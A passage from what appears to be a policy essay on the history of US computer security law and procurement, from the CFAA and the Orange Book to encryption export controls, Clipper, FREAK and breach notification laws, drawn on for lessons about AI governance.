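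The Supreme Court chose the narrower reading in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His password was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the case depended on the word "so" in the definition, which covers information a user "is not entitled so to obtain". The government took this to mean "not entitled to obtain in those circumstances". Six justices took it to mean "not entitled to obtain by using the computer". Van Buren was entitled to do that, so he had not committed this crime, whatever his motive. The three dissenters compared him to someone who has permission to enter land for one purpose but uses it for another.

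The title of Project DisCo's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, a post on a technology trade association's blog, overstates the ruling. Researchers are now much safer if they break a website's rules about why people may use it, but not if they get past a password, and Morris would still be guilty. In a footnote, the Court also declined to say whether a written policy alone, with no technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits.

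In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to make such systems safer. Morris would have failed this test because he wrote the worm to be hard to find and stop, and released it at MIT to hide where it came from.

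Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said the Justice Department had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith research. If so, the policy changed less than the announcement suggested. It is also only a promise about how prosecutors will behave. Nobody can rely on it in court, according to the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the department's manual, and a later administration could withdraw it. Companies can still sue researchers under the Act, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq, *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*.

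The amount of research the Act has prevented is hard to measure, since research that nobody did leaves no record. Most of the evidence comes from researchers' accounts of their own caution. The Justice Department clearly thought the problem was real enough to write a policy about it. Bommasani and colleagues want similar protection for outsiders who test AI models.

### Attackers and makers

Prosecution conflicts with the strong version of the innovation-first view. After the worm, the government searched homes and offices, seized computers and convicted a graduate student of a felony. Prosecution is compatible with the weak version, because it did not require Sun, Berkeley or any campus to do anything. Someone who wants small government can even welcome it. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *High Court Got It Right in Van Buren v. U.S* supports prosecuting people who hack past restrictions,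 but not people who break terms of service. Thierer's case for targeted law supports a similar approach.

But the Act also limits what private firms can do to protect themselves. A company that breaks into an attacker's computer to get its data back is probably committing the same crime as the attacker. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*, some lawmakers have tried to change this. For now, anyone who wants to leave defence to the market has to accept this limit.

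The cases give more support to the view that policymakers missed a chance. Convicting Morris did not fix any security holes. After the worm, intruders got into several more internet systems through a software hole that was already known. GAO found that in one case the vendor had not supplied the fix, and in another the site had not installed it. Neither failure was a crime, so a prosecutor could do nothing about them.

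People who remember the disappointments of government testing have a different reason to care about these cases. If official testing is slow and narrow, security depends more on outsiders who examine products on their own initiative, and the Act made their work riskier. The history of prosecution matters least to people who stress public funding, although the low arrest rate is partly due to a shortage of trained investigators, which public money could fix.

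Lawmakers could have acted against software makers but did not. The two bills GAO described in 1989 would have made it easier to punish people who spread viruses and allowed victims to sue them. Congress added a right to sue to the Act in 1994, but in 2001 it barred suits under that right for the negligent design of hardware or software.

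## Government as buyer and examiner

Software makers had little to fear from prosecutors, but many of them wanted to sell to the Pentagon. From the late 1970s, some defence officials hoped to use this interest to improve security without ordering companies to make changes. They would publish a set of security grades, test commercial products against them for free, and let government buyers require a particular grade.

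### Grading what companies already sold

The plan came mainly from Steve Walker, who moved from ARPA to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978. Until then the department had mostly paid contractors to build custom secure systems. Walker wanted ordinary computer companies to put security into the products they sold to everybody. Lipner thinks the companies disliked this less than building to a government specification.

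Walker proposed putting the testing centre in the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency now called NIST. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, when he explained this to the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, in August 1980, Inman pounded his desk and said he would go to the President to stop it. Then he calmed down and offered to host the centre at the NSA. Walker did not know that Inman had already settled the matter privately with Walker's boss. The centre opened at the NSA in 1981, with Roger Schell as its deputy director.

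Its staff circulated a first draft of the criteria in May 1982, received enough comments to fill several file drawers, and published the Orange Book in August 1983. Some agencies wanted it to be optional, arguing that nobody had shown a real threat, but a new edition, the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), became a binding standard for the department's own systems.

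Each of the seven classes includes the requirements of the classes below it. The last column of the table gives Lipner's count of completed evaluations.

| Class | What it adds | Example in the 1982 draft | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing: for products that failed to reach a higher class | None | None listed |
| C1 | Users log in and can keep other people out of their files | Unix | 1 |
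| C2 | A record of what each user does; no leftover data in reused storage | RACF, ACF2 | 32 |
| B1 | Labels such as "Secret" on data, and compulsory rules based on them | GCOS with added security | 28 |
| B2 | Compulsory rules for everything in the system, and a search for hidden channels | Multics | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse, which checks every access | The Multics that Project Guardian never finished | 5 |
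| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design follows the security rules | SCOMP and three other projects | 4 |

The biggest step is from C2 to B1. In the C classes, a file's owner decides who may read it, which is called discretionary access control. Suppose an analyst lets one colleague read a secret report, and the colleague then runs a program that somebody has tampered with. The program has all the colleague's permissions, so the access controls, working as designed, let it read the report and copy it into a file that anyone can open.

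At B1 and above, the computer also enforces compulsory rules, known as mandatory access control. It labels the report Secret, and ordinary users cannot change the label or make exceptions to it. When the tampered program tries to copy the report into a file for people without clearances, the computer blocks the copy, as the Bell–LaPadula model requires.

A program could still leak secrets indirectly. For example, it might keep the processor busy until exactly ten past three, so that a program with no clearance could read a message from the time its own turn came. Companies seeking a rating of B2 or higher had to look for such hidden channels. In practice they could not remove them all, and blocking them often slowed the computer for honest users.

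The highest classes were mainly about assurance. An A1 system had no more security features than a B3 system, but its makers had to prove that the design obeyed the rules, though they did not have to prove anything about the code. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built tools for automated proof, called proving only the design a "travesty of mathematical proof", because one team might write the code while another wrote the specification. Peter Neumann, who had worked on PSOS, replied that proving the code correct was pointless if the design was wrong.

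Schaefer, the centre's chief scientist, helped write the Orange Book, and in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* he explains why it had so few classes. A MITRE report had proposed letting developers choose the requirements that suited each job. Schell, who had spent years dealing with military purchasing, successfully argued for a single scale of classes instead. He said procurement officers knew how to write a purchase order but not how to compare technical designs, so they needed to be able to ask for a B2 or better.

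### How an evaluation ran

An evaluation cost the company no fee, though it took a lot of staff time. It went roughly like this:

1. The company submitted a product and named the class it was aiming for.
2. A team from the centre, with help from non-profit contractors such as MITRE, studied the design and the tests of its security features.
3. Where the wording of the Orange Book was unclear, the team sought an official interpretation, which then applied to later evaluations too.
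4. The centre awarded a class and put the product on its Evaluated Products List. Companies could quote the list in advertisements, and agencies could use it to write purchase orders.

Interpreting the criteria caused much of the trouble. The people who wrote them had worked in the same small field for years and thought their terms were clear, but they often disagreed when evaluators asked what a phrase meant. An interpretation could take weeks, months or years, and a company that guessed wrong in the meantime might have to redesign its product. Schaefer adds that interpretations always seemed to create new requirements, a problem that became known as "criteria creep".

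Lipner tells the companies' side. The Orange Book required little paperwork for C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding detailed design documents for both. Companies hired people to write these documents, which their own engineers had no use for. A former employee of one vendor told Lipner that evaluators required a computer used only for administration to isolate its security software from untrusted programs, even though no outsider could run a program on it. The companies also complained that many evaluators were recent graduates who knew less about the products than the people who had built them. Schaefer, who was on the evaluators' side, largely agrees that there were too few experienced people.

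Because the classes were all-or-nothing, a very strong design could get a very low grade. The people who wrote the classes used KVM/370, which the System Development Corporation built to run several simulated computers on one IBM mainframe, as one of their examples for A1. It had the structure and proofs for A1, but its security core could not tell apart two people who shared one simulated computer, so it missed a requirement of the C classes. Schaefer believes it would have received a D.

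### RACF gets a C1

IBM's mainframe program RACF should have easily earned a C2, since the 1982 draft had used it as an example of that class. In 1984 the centre gave it a C1, the only C1 the centre ever awarded.

Lipner and Schaefer give different reasons. Lipner remembers people discussing object reuse, the rule that a user given disk space must not be able to read what the last user left there. IBM's engineers thought enforcing this would slow the machine too much. Schaefer blames auditing, the record of who did what. IBM's customers wanted to be able to switch it off to speed up their computers, and IBM let them. C2 required both, so both men could be right. Lipner points out that the surviving documents do not settle the matter.

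On either account, IBM judged that its customers preferred speed to a higher grade. The requirement was achievable, since the rival product ACF2 controlled object reuse and earned a C2 at about the same time. Schaefer, who presented the certificate to IBM's representative, writes that he and the centre's director were the ones embarrassed.

Later drafts left out all the examples, so evaluators had no real systems to measure a new product against. Lipner thinks this gave them more room to interpret the wording.

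### Why the strongest systems didn't sell

The centre's staff cared most about the classes from B2 up. They called B1 "training wheels" because they expected companies to learn on it and then build what the military really needed. Lipner counted 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, only 15 of them at B2 or above. Buyers had fewer than 15 distinct products to choose from at those levels, because the count includes new versions of the same product, and several of the 15 evaluations were of SCOMP versions.

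In 1981 Digital Equipment began a project to build an A1 system for its VAX computers. It had a prototype by 1984, but outside customers did not start full testing until late 1989. By then the hardware was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer models. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in a building. The system was also designed for many people sharing one machine, but customers were now buying workstations. Export restrictions would have made it hard to sell even to close NATO allies. Some people on the project thought there were enough buyers anyway, but Lipner, the manager responsible, disagreed and cancelled the project in 1990.

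Honeywell did finish SCOMP, which in 1985 became the first system to reach A1. The company sold fewer than 30 and never broke even on it. When Honeywell considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with B3, and the company dropped the mathematical proofs.

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. High-security systems took so long to build and evaluate that they were expensive and out of date when they went on sale. Agencies bought newer, cheaper systems instead, and with few sales, vendors had to charge even more for each copy.

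Government buyers often did not support the government's own standard. They announced strict security requirements and then waived them. When the Air Force wanted to specify a B2 operating system, a procurement officer refused because only Multics qualified, which made the requirement anticompetitive. Other buyers insisted on A1, and at least one on a class A2 that did not exist, when B1 would have been enough. Schaefer admits he could not persuade the centre's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product on the centre's own list.

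Part of the problem was that the compulsory rules were hard to work with. The Naval Research Laboratory tried an email system based on the Bell–LaPadula model and found it almost unusable. Private companies didn't have Secret and Top Secret files. Banks worried more about people altering records than about people reading them, and the National Research Council thought the Orange Book gave too little attention to the risk of alteration.

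More determined government buying might have kept a few of these systems on the market, but it would not have made them popular, because they solved a problem most customers did not have.

### C2 by '92

By the late 1980s the centre had lowered its goals. A government committee decided in 1987 that agencies handling national security information must use systems of class C2, and the centre promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". The policy bound the agencies but not the companies, so it was still a procurement standard.

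Lipner thinks it worked, more or less by default. Most companies put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation, and agencies then found it hard to buy one that had not been evaluated. Judging by his numbers, the success seems to have been slower and messier. The centre had completed 30 evaluations in all classes by the end of 1992. The rush came in 1994 and 1995, when it completed 28. Of the 56 evaluations after 1990, 20 were C2 and 24 were B1, although repeat evaluations inflate the B1 figure.

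A C2 rating also covered less than a buyer might assume. The National Research Council found in 1991 that the centre had rated every computer without its network software, and that adding the software voided the rating. As late as 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a machine with no network connection and a disabled floppy drive. The Morris worm had got in through network programs, so a campus could not have used such a rating to judge its exposure to the next worm.

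### Was it worth the trouble?

According to Lipner, the Orange Book showed that governments could evaluate commercial products, made companies more aware of security and eventually led to international cooperation. It also sent researchers and some companies into what he calls "blind alleys", namely compulsory controls, mathematical models of them, excessive paperwork and user-set controls that nobody used. He concludes that the negatives appear to outweigh the positives, and that the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products.

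One reply is that the C2 features became normal, since practically every operating system now has logins, file permissions and a record of security events. Lipner accepts this but leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway. RACF and ACF2 were on sale before the Orange Book existed, which suggests the market was already moving in this direction. But they do not show whether it would have moved as far without the Orange Book, or whether companies that sold smaller computers would have followed.

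Schaefer is more favourable to the idea but more critical of how it was carried out. He thinks companies would not have built trusted systems without a published standard to aim at, and that it had to come by the 1980s. He says the centre should have asked procurement officers to review the wording and taken more care over the glossary. His main criticism is that evaluations were so slow and unpredictable that they drove companies away. He still defends the seven fixed classes.

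Both men had a stake in this. Schaefer helped to write the Orange Book, while Lipner reviewed drafts of it, cancelled Digital's A1 system and later worked at Microsoft. Their disagreement matters because, if Schaefer is right, a better-run centre might have succeeded. The sales figures support Lipner's view. Hardly anyone bought SCOMP even after it got through the process, and the centre's own managers avoided Multics after it had earned its B2 rating.

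This history is better evidence for the innovation-first view than the Morris worm is. Experts wrote the standard carefully and the government paid to test products, but the market still chose other products. However, companies were free to ignore the Orange Book, so we cannot infer from its failure what a legal duty would have achieved.

### The Common Criteria

The American centre accepted only American products, so other governments set up their own schemes. In 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain agreed on joint criteria that gave a product one score for its features and another for assurance. British experts in particular thought the Orange Book was wrong to combine the two, because a simple product could not get a good grade even if its makers had proved it correct. American companies that wanted to sell in Europe then had to go through two evaluations.

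An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced both sets of rules at the end of the 1990s. By 2015, 17 countries were conducting evaluations under it and another nine accepted the results. It uses "protection profiles", each listing the requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall, instead of a single scale. This is close to the menu that Schell had argued against, and Schaefer thinks it produces a mass of slightly different profiles that even expert buyers struggle to compare.

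The American branch of the scheme handed most of the testing to private laboratories, and the government checked their work. Hardy counted eight laboratories and about 50 approved products by 2004.

In its first years the new scheme kept the old practices, including the design documents and frequent interpretations. By then a new industry of independent researchers was finding holes in commercial software, and evaluated products proved no safer under attack than others. This was a much more serious failure than slowness, because an agency could tolerate waiting years for an evaluation if it then learned which product was harder to break into.

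Some of the participating countries were questioning the process by 2005. In 2014, about thirty years after the Orange Book, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American scheme, announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not bring enough security to justify their cost. It would test particular features instead of trying to grade a whole operating system. The current form of this approach is NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022), which followed a major revision in 2015.

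### Two ciphers

The Orange Book was one government attempt to steer the computer industry through purchasing. Another began with a 1965 law that told the National Bureau of Standards to write uniform standards for federal computing. Most of these standards also did badly. For a time, the bureau limited agencies to three approved programming languages, but companies such as Microsoft and Apple preferred more capable languages that were not on the list. Agencies bought these companies' cheaper, better products, and the bureau dropped the restriction by the mid-1980s. It has since withdrawn nearly all its computing standards.

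Encryption is the main exception. The bureau asked for proposals for a standard cipher in 1973 and 1974 and received one serious candidate, from IBM. After a review with the NSA, it published the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Critics suspected that the NSA had weakened the design, and Choi writes that later evidence confirmed this. Still, DES became the most widely used cipher in the world, and banks relied on it to protect cash-machine transactions.

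DES finally failed because its keys were too short. A 56-bit key allows 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possibilities. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours by trying possible keys one after another.

NIST chose the replacement by open competition. Cryptographers from several countries submitted designs and spent years trying to break each other's. The NSA decided not to enter, since a government design would have made the contest look rigged. Two Belgians won, and NIST published their cipher in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES. Its shortest key has 128 bits, and a machine that could try every DES key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every key of that length. Choi cites an estimate of $250 billion for the economic benefit of AES.

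He offers several reasons why ciphers succeeded where other software standards failed. A cipher does only one thing. People can compare two ciphers for strength and speed, and NIST can check whether a product implements the winner correctly. Each key and message has exactly one right answer, so a laboratory only has to run test cases and check the results. A cipher's strength is harder to measure, but years of public attempts to break it are a good substitute. Government also had to use these standards, which gave manufacturers a first group of customers.

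NIST also had failures in cryptography. In the 1990s the government promoted the Clipper chip, whose cipher came from the NSA. The government would hold a spare key to every device so that it could decrypt messages. NIST received 318 comments against the proposal and two in favour, adopted it anyway, and hardly anyone bought the chip. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had apparently rigged, and it withdrew its approval after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013. These failures do not cancel out the success of AES, but they show that NIST's reputation depends on its independence from the NSA.

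### Half a million identical desktops

The Air Force used a software contract to make its computers more secure, without any new technology. In the early 2000s its chief information officer, John Gilligan, learned from NSA penetration testers that they usually got into Air Force computers through known flaws and careless settings. The Air Force was then merging dozens of Microsoft contracts into one, and Gilligan used the new contract to get Windows delivered with the same locked-down settings on roughly half a million computers.

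The Air Force reported that the time it needed to install an urgent patch fell from 57 days to 72 hours, and that it saved about $100 million. Technicians no longer had to check each patch against many different set-ups. In 2007 the White House budget office told all agencies to adopt similar settings for Windows XP and Vista by February 2008.

NIST published the settings, so private companies could copy them for free, though it is unclear how many did. The Air Force's figures measure how fast it patched, not how many break-ins it had. But most of the incidents CERT had seen by 1990 involved weak passwords or fixes nobody had installed, so faster patching probably helped a lot.

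### What a buyer can change

In all these cases, the market share the government needed depended on what it was asking for. Half a million computers were a small part of Microsoft's sales, but changing their settings was cheap, so even a modest customer could get its way. An A1 system took most of a decade to build, and hardly anyone except the government wanted one. The government would have had to buy enough copies to pay for the whole project, and it bought far fewer.

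It also helped if somebody could test the result. An examiner can check whether a computer has the approved settings, or whether a program encrypts a test message correctly. Evaluators of operating systems were trying to judge whether millions of possible interactions contained a mistake, and they ended up examining documents because that was something they could do.

The Clipper chip's failure suggests that what customers want may matter most. The chip was a narrow product that laboratories could test and the government was ready to buy, but people refused it because they did not want encryption to which someone else had a key. IBM's customers had similarly preferred a faster mainframe to a complete audit record. Government buying power worked best when it gave customers a standard version of something they already wanted.

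There are only a few cases here, and much of the evidence comes from the people who ran them. Still, they help explain why people who cite government purchasing as a success, such as Stewart Gloster and Bruce, and people who remember its failures can both be right.

### The supplier rules of 2021

The federal government tried again after Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and used it to get into several agencies. President Biden's executive order of May 2021 told NIST to define secure software development practices, and the government planned to buy only from companies that followed them.

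NIST published its Secure Software Development Framework in 2022. It recommends that companies prepare their staff and tools, protect their code from tampering, write secure software, and respond to flaws found later. Companies decide how to follow these practices, and the framework does not define any outcome that an outsider could measure. Choi reports that Microsoft led work on the framework in order to head off more rigid rules. The framework resembles Microsoft's own method for developing secure software, which Lipner had created.

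The budget office then told agencies to collect a signed form from each supplier stating that it followed the main practices. The deadlines were June 2024 for critical software and September 2024 for the rest. A company that lied could face a fraud case, but no laboratory examined the software. In January 2025, just before leaving office, President Biden ordered suppliers to send evidence as well and told CISA to check it. President Trump cancelled those requirements in June 2025.

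In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the instruction to collect the forms, arguing that the process was burdensome and put compliance ahead of security. Each agency now decides what to ask of its suppliers and may still use the form. NIST's framework remains available as voluntary advice.

The new rules avoided some of the Orange Book's mistakes. They applied to software that companies were already selling to everyone, and signing a form took much less work than years of evaluation. But the forms did not help buyers tell careful suppliers from careless ones, since both would sign the same statement. The requirement was in force for about a year and a half, which is too short to show whether the software improved, and a few more years might not have shown it either, because nobody was testing the software.

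## Rules that required security and rules that held it back

A software company that did not want federal customers could ignore the Orange Book and the supplier forms, but it would have had to follow a mandate. The innovation-first argument depends on the claim that there was no mandate after the Morris worm. One was already law when the worm struck, but it applied to the government's own offices.

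### The Computer Security Act

Congress's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) took effect on 8 January 1988, ten months before the worm. It grew out of a dispute over who should be in charge of securing government computers. In 1984 a directive from President Reagan made the head of the NSA responsible for the security of government information systems. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a privacy group's page on the law, quotes a memo in which Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, admitted that the agency had "engineered" the directive. After the directive, officials began visiting companies that sold database access and asking about their foreign customers. Many in Congress did not want an intelligence agency supervising civilian computers.

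Congress made the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST later that year, responsible for writing standards for unclassified federal computers. The bureau had to use the NSA's technical guidelines only where it found them suitable. The NSA kept responsibility for classified systems, and NIST later explained this division to agencies in a bulletin.

The Act gave each federal agency three duties:

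1. Within six months, list the computer systems that held sensitive information.
2. Within a year, write a security plan for each of them and send copies to the bureau and the NSA for comment.
3. Regularly train everyone who managed, used or ran those systems.

When the worm arrived, agencies were supposed to have finished their lists and had two months left to write the plans. GAO concluded in 1990 that the planning had limited impact because agencies had not put many of the planned protections in place.

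The duties also covered contractors who ran computers on the government's behalf. The Act did not cover a company's own computers or the products it sold, and Section 8 ruled out using the Act to control privately owned information. The Act probably did not cover a university that ran its own research machines on a federal grant either.

The roles of NIST and the NSA were never fully separate. In 1989 they signed an agreement that set up a joint working group with three members from each agency, and in 1991 NIST proposed a digital signature standard that the NSA had designed.

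### What software makers had to do

In general, a company that sold an operating system or a mail program had no specific legal duty to make it secure, fix its flaws or disclose them, though regulators did examine the software inside aircraft and medical devices. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, describes the disclosure of flaws as mainly voluntary until September 2026, when a European law changed that.

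Rosenbaum and Garcia Quint's first premise therefore holds, at least for the companies that matter to their argument. Congress put no security duty on Sun, Digital or Microsoft after the worm. But in the same years the government was restricting encryption, one of the main tools those companies could have used to protect their customers.

### Security that stayed inside the Pentagon

There is some truth in the common claim that the internet's designers forgot about security. *SoK* (2016), a survey of protocol design, points out that David Clark's well-known 1988 paper on the philosophy behind the internet protocols does not contain the word "security". In the mailing-list discussion in which Ricker described the military's research funding, Brian Carpenter, who worked at the physics laboratory CERN, recalled that the security sections of standards documents were very weak for many years.

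The historian Bradley Fidler thinks this story is incomplete. *Cybersecurity governance* (Fidler, 2017) traces how the Defense Department ran networks and network security as separate programmes in the 1970s and 1980s and restricted the security work to military networks. Fidler concludes that the lack of security technology on the early internet was "not an oversight" but a necessary compromise.

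According to Fidler's interview in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019), work on an encryption system for a parallel military network began in 1973, and the system was running by 1976. In 1983 the military decided that Arpanet had grown too large to be safe and moved its own computers to a separate network. The civilian internet was adopting its permanent protocols that same year, but the encryption work never reached it.

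An article on the site of Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, is more critical. According to the article, Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn, who designed the internet's core protocols, suggested building encryption into them, and the intelligence agencies objected without publicly explaining why. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a hint in a paper that Cerf co-wrote in 1983. But the claim is consistent with Fidler's account, in which the defence establishment also kept the technology to itself.

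This changes the argument about a missed window. Bommasani and colleagues describe policymakers who responded to incidents without strengthening the foundations. If Fidler is right, one part of the government had a way to strengthen them before most policymakers had heard of the network, and chose not to share it. It is harder to judge whether that choice was necessary. Sharing the technology would have helped foreign governments hide their messages. The technology would also have been awkward to use, because public-key cryptography was only just appearing.

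Encryption would not have stopped the Morris worm either. The worm spread over permitted connections between machines, and encrypting those connections would not have blocked it. Most of all, the internet lacked a way to check where messages came from. Its core protocols do not authenticate senders, as Kostyuk and Landau explain in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) recounts how Steve Bellovin warned around the time of the worm that an attacker could pose as a trusted machine and run commands on others. Someone did this to the computers of the security researcher Tsutomu Shimomura in December 1994, in an attack usually attributed to Kevin Mitnick.

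Adding such checks afterwards has been slow. DNSSEC, which puts digital signatures on the internet's directory of names and addresses, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still in single digits. *From TCP/IP to MCP* attributes this partly to a collective action problem. A signature is useful only if somebody checks it, so neither signers nor checkers gain much by going first. This locks in the unsigned system, as with forged email.

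### Encryption as a weapon

Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside government used encryption. When university researchers began to publish on it, the NSA tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding them, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2024). In 1977 an NSA employee warned the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, that a coming symposium might break the arms export rules. Vermeer attributes the warning to the agency, although the employee said he was writing as a private citizen. After bad press and hearings in Congress, the NSA began talking to universities openly, and by the early 1980s the two sides had agreed on limited, mostly voluntary reviews of research papers.

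American law classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell products that used it abroad, and the NSA reviewed the applications. From 1992, software companies could get quick approval if they used certain ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. DES, which was already ageing, had 65,536 times as many. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found the key to an encrypted Netscape session in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines that were otherwise idle.

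The limits applied only to exports, but they weakened products at home too. Netscape made a version of its browser with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everyone else. Until mid-1996 people could download only the weak one, so many Americans used it. IBM's Lotus Notes gave foreign customers 64-bit keys but handed 24 of the bits to the NSA, which had to guess only the other 40. MIT could not freely export Kerberos, so it released a version with the encryption cut out, called Bones. Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, put encryption back in. Young and a colleague later wrote the library that became OpenSSL, which much of the web still uses.

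The controls did not stop people who really wanted strong encryption from getting it. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away an email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. The customs service investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, which anyone could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer.

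### How the Clipper chip worked

The government's alternative to banning strong encryption was to keep a spare key. In 1992 AT&T had announced a device that scrambled telephone calls with DES. Officials persuaded the company to use a chip of their own instead, and the White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. A call worked roughly like this:

1. The two phones agreed on a new key for the call.
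2. Each chip encrypted this key with its own permanent key. It added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors, and scrambled the whole block again with a key that all the chips shared.
3. The chip sent the block at the start of the call. The other chip refused to decrypt anything unless the checksum was right.
4. Police with legal authority to listen could unscramble the block and read the serial number. Two government agencies each held half of that chip's permanent key. With both halves, the police could recover the key to the call.

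In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the key escrow system. The block of data meant to give police access was checked with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a device could try random blocks until the other chip accepted one. This took about 42 minutes on average, which was too slow for telephone calls but fast enough for email. The two sides could then use the government's cipher while the police found nothing useful in the block. People with something to hide could therefore avoid the surveillance, while honest customers still had to trust the agencies that held their keys.

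Clipper sold poorly anyway. In a 1996 study requested by Congress, the National Research Council concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks. The government also ran into trouble in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish a cipher, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is a form of speech. The government dropped most of the export limits in January 2000.

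### Weak ciphers in 2015

The weak ciphers outlived the rules. Servers and browsers had to support export-grade encryption in the 1990s so that they could talk to foreign customers, and many programmers never took it out. In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK that used these leftovers:

1. A browser asked a website for a strong connection.
2. An attacker on the same network, for example in a café, changed the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
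3. A server that still supported it answered with a 512-bit RSA key, and a bug in several browsers made them accept it.
4. The attacker found the prime factors of the key, which took around seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same temporary key for a long time, so the attacker could then read or alter other people's connections.

More than a third of websites with trusted encryption were vulnerable, including the NSA's own. Two months later, researchers published Logjam, an attack that exploited a different export-grade method. Vermeer adds a case from 2023 involving TETRA, a European radio standard that police forces use, in which one cipher cut its 80-bit key to 32 bits.

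### How much did the restrictions cost?

The American government's restrictions on encryption are the best evidence that it slowed computer security. The government changed AT&T's product before launch, pushed programming work abroad and left security holes that engineers were still fixing fifteen years after the rules ended. Vermeer also finds some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign ones, and thinks the restrictions weakened security inside the United States by slowing the use of encryption.

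The NSA both hindered and helped private security. Landau's *Under the Radar* (2014) says the agency worked against private communications security from the 1980s until the mid-1990s, but had told IBM in the 1970s that Soviet agents were listening to its executives' calls. DES also shows both sides. One of IBM's earlier designs had a 64-bit key, and according to a partly declassified NSA history, the final 56 bits were a compromise. The shorter key made the cipher 256 times easier to break by guessing. But researchers found in the early 1990s that its designers had protected it against a method of attack that the public did not know about in 1975.

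Restrictions cannot explain all the delay, either. Google began encrypting Gmail by default only in 2010, ten years after the restrictions ended. Landau reports that Yahoo and Microsoft did not follow until 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA was tapping the companies' internal links. Before that, few customers had asked for strong protection. The NSA itself moved towards helping companies secure their networks from the mid-1990s, and around the beginning of December 2026 it joined eight companies in urging everyone to adopt encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

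The government wrote these rules to preserve its ability to eavesdrop, not to require security, and that matters for the argument over AI. Someone who wants the law to require secure software can accept this history and still argue that a rule meant to improve security would have improved it. People who put innovation first can reply that the same government writes both kinds of rule, and that officials with an interest in surveillance will help write the next one. The NSA's role in NIST's standards gives them some grounds for this.

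### The mandates that came later

Governments eventually imposed binding security rules. The table lists the main ones that apply outside government. For years these rules applied to organisations that hold personal data, not to software developers.

| Rule | In force | Who has the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US safeguards rules for financial firms | 2001 for banks, 2003 for others | Banks, lenders and similar firms | Keep a written security programme |
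| California breach notification law | July 2003 | Anyone doing business in the state who holds personal data | Tell people when an intruder gets their unencrypted data |
| HIPAA Security Rule | April 2005 for most | Health insurers, hospitals and most doctors | Assess risks and protect electronic health records |
| California connected devices law | January 2020 | Makers of devices that connect to the internet | Include reasonable security features, such as a different password for each device |
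| British product security rules | April 2024 | Makers, importers and sellers of consumer devices | No shared default passwords; say how long updates will last |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | September 2026 for reporting, December 2027 for the rest | Makers of most hardware and software | Build in security, fix flaws and report attacks |

Only the breach notification laws have a well-measured effect on crime. California passed the first one after hackers reached the payroll records of about 265,000 state employees in 2002 and the employees heard about it weeks later. The law did not specify how companies should protect data, but it applied only to unencrypted data, so a company that encrypted its records could avoid sending its customers an embarrassing letter.

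In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint revealed that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as businesses. At first it notified only about 35,000 Californians, because California was the only state whose law required it. After an outcry it wrote to about 110,000 people elsewhere. Other states began to pass similar laws, and by 2018 all fifty had one.

Because the states acted in different years, researchers could compare those that had a law with those that did not yet have one. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti did this using identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They found no significant effect in data from 2002 to 2006. In a 2011 paper using data up to 2009, they found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. Fabio Bisogni and Hadi Asghari, using data on breaches and identity thefts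 from 2005 to 2017, also found a slight reduction.

These effects are small, and complaints are an imperfect measure. Someone who gets a breach letter may be more likely to notice and report a theft, which would hide part of the benefit. The laws may also have benefits that theft figures don't measure. In interviews that UC Berkeley's law clinic published in 2007, chief security officers said they used news of other companies' breaches to get money and attention for their own work.

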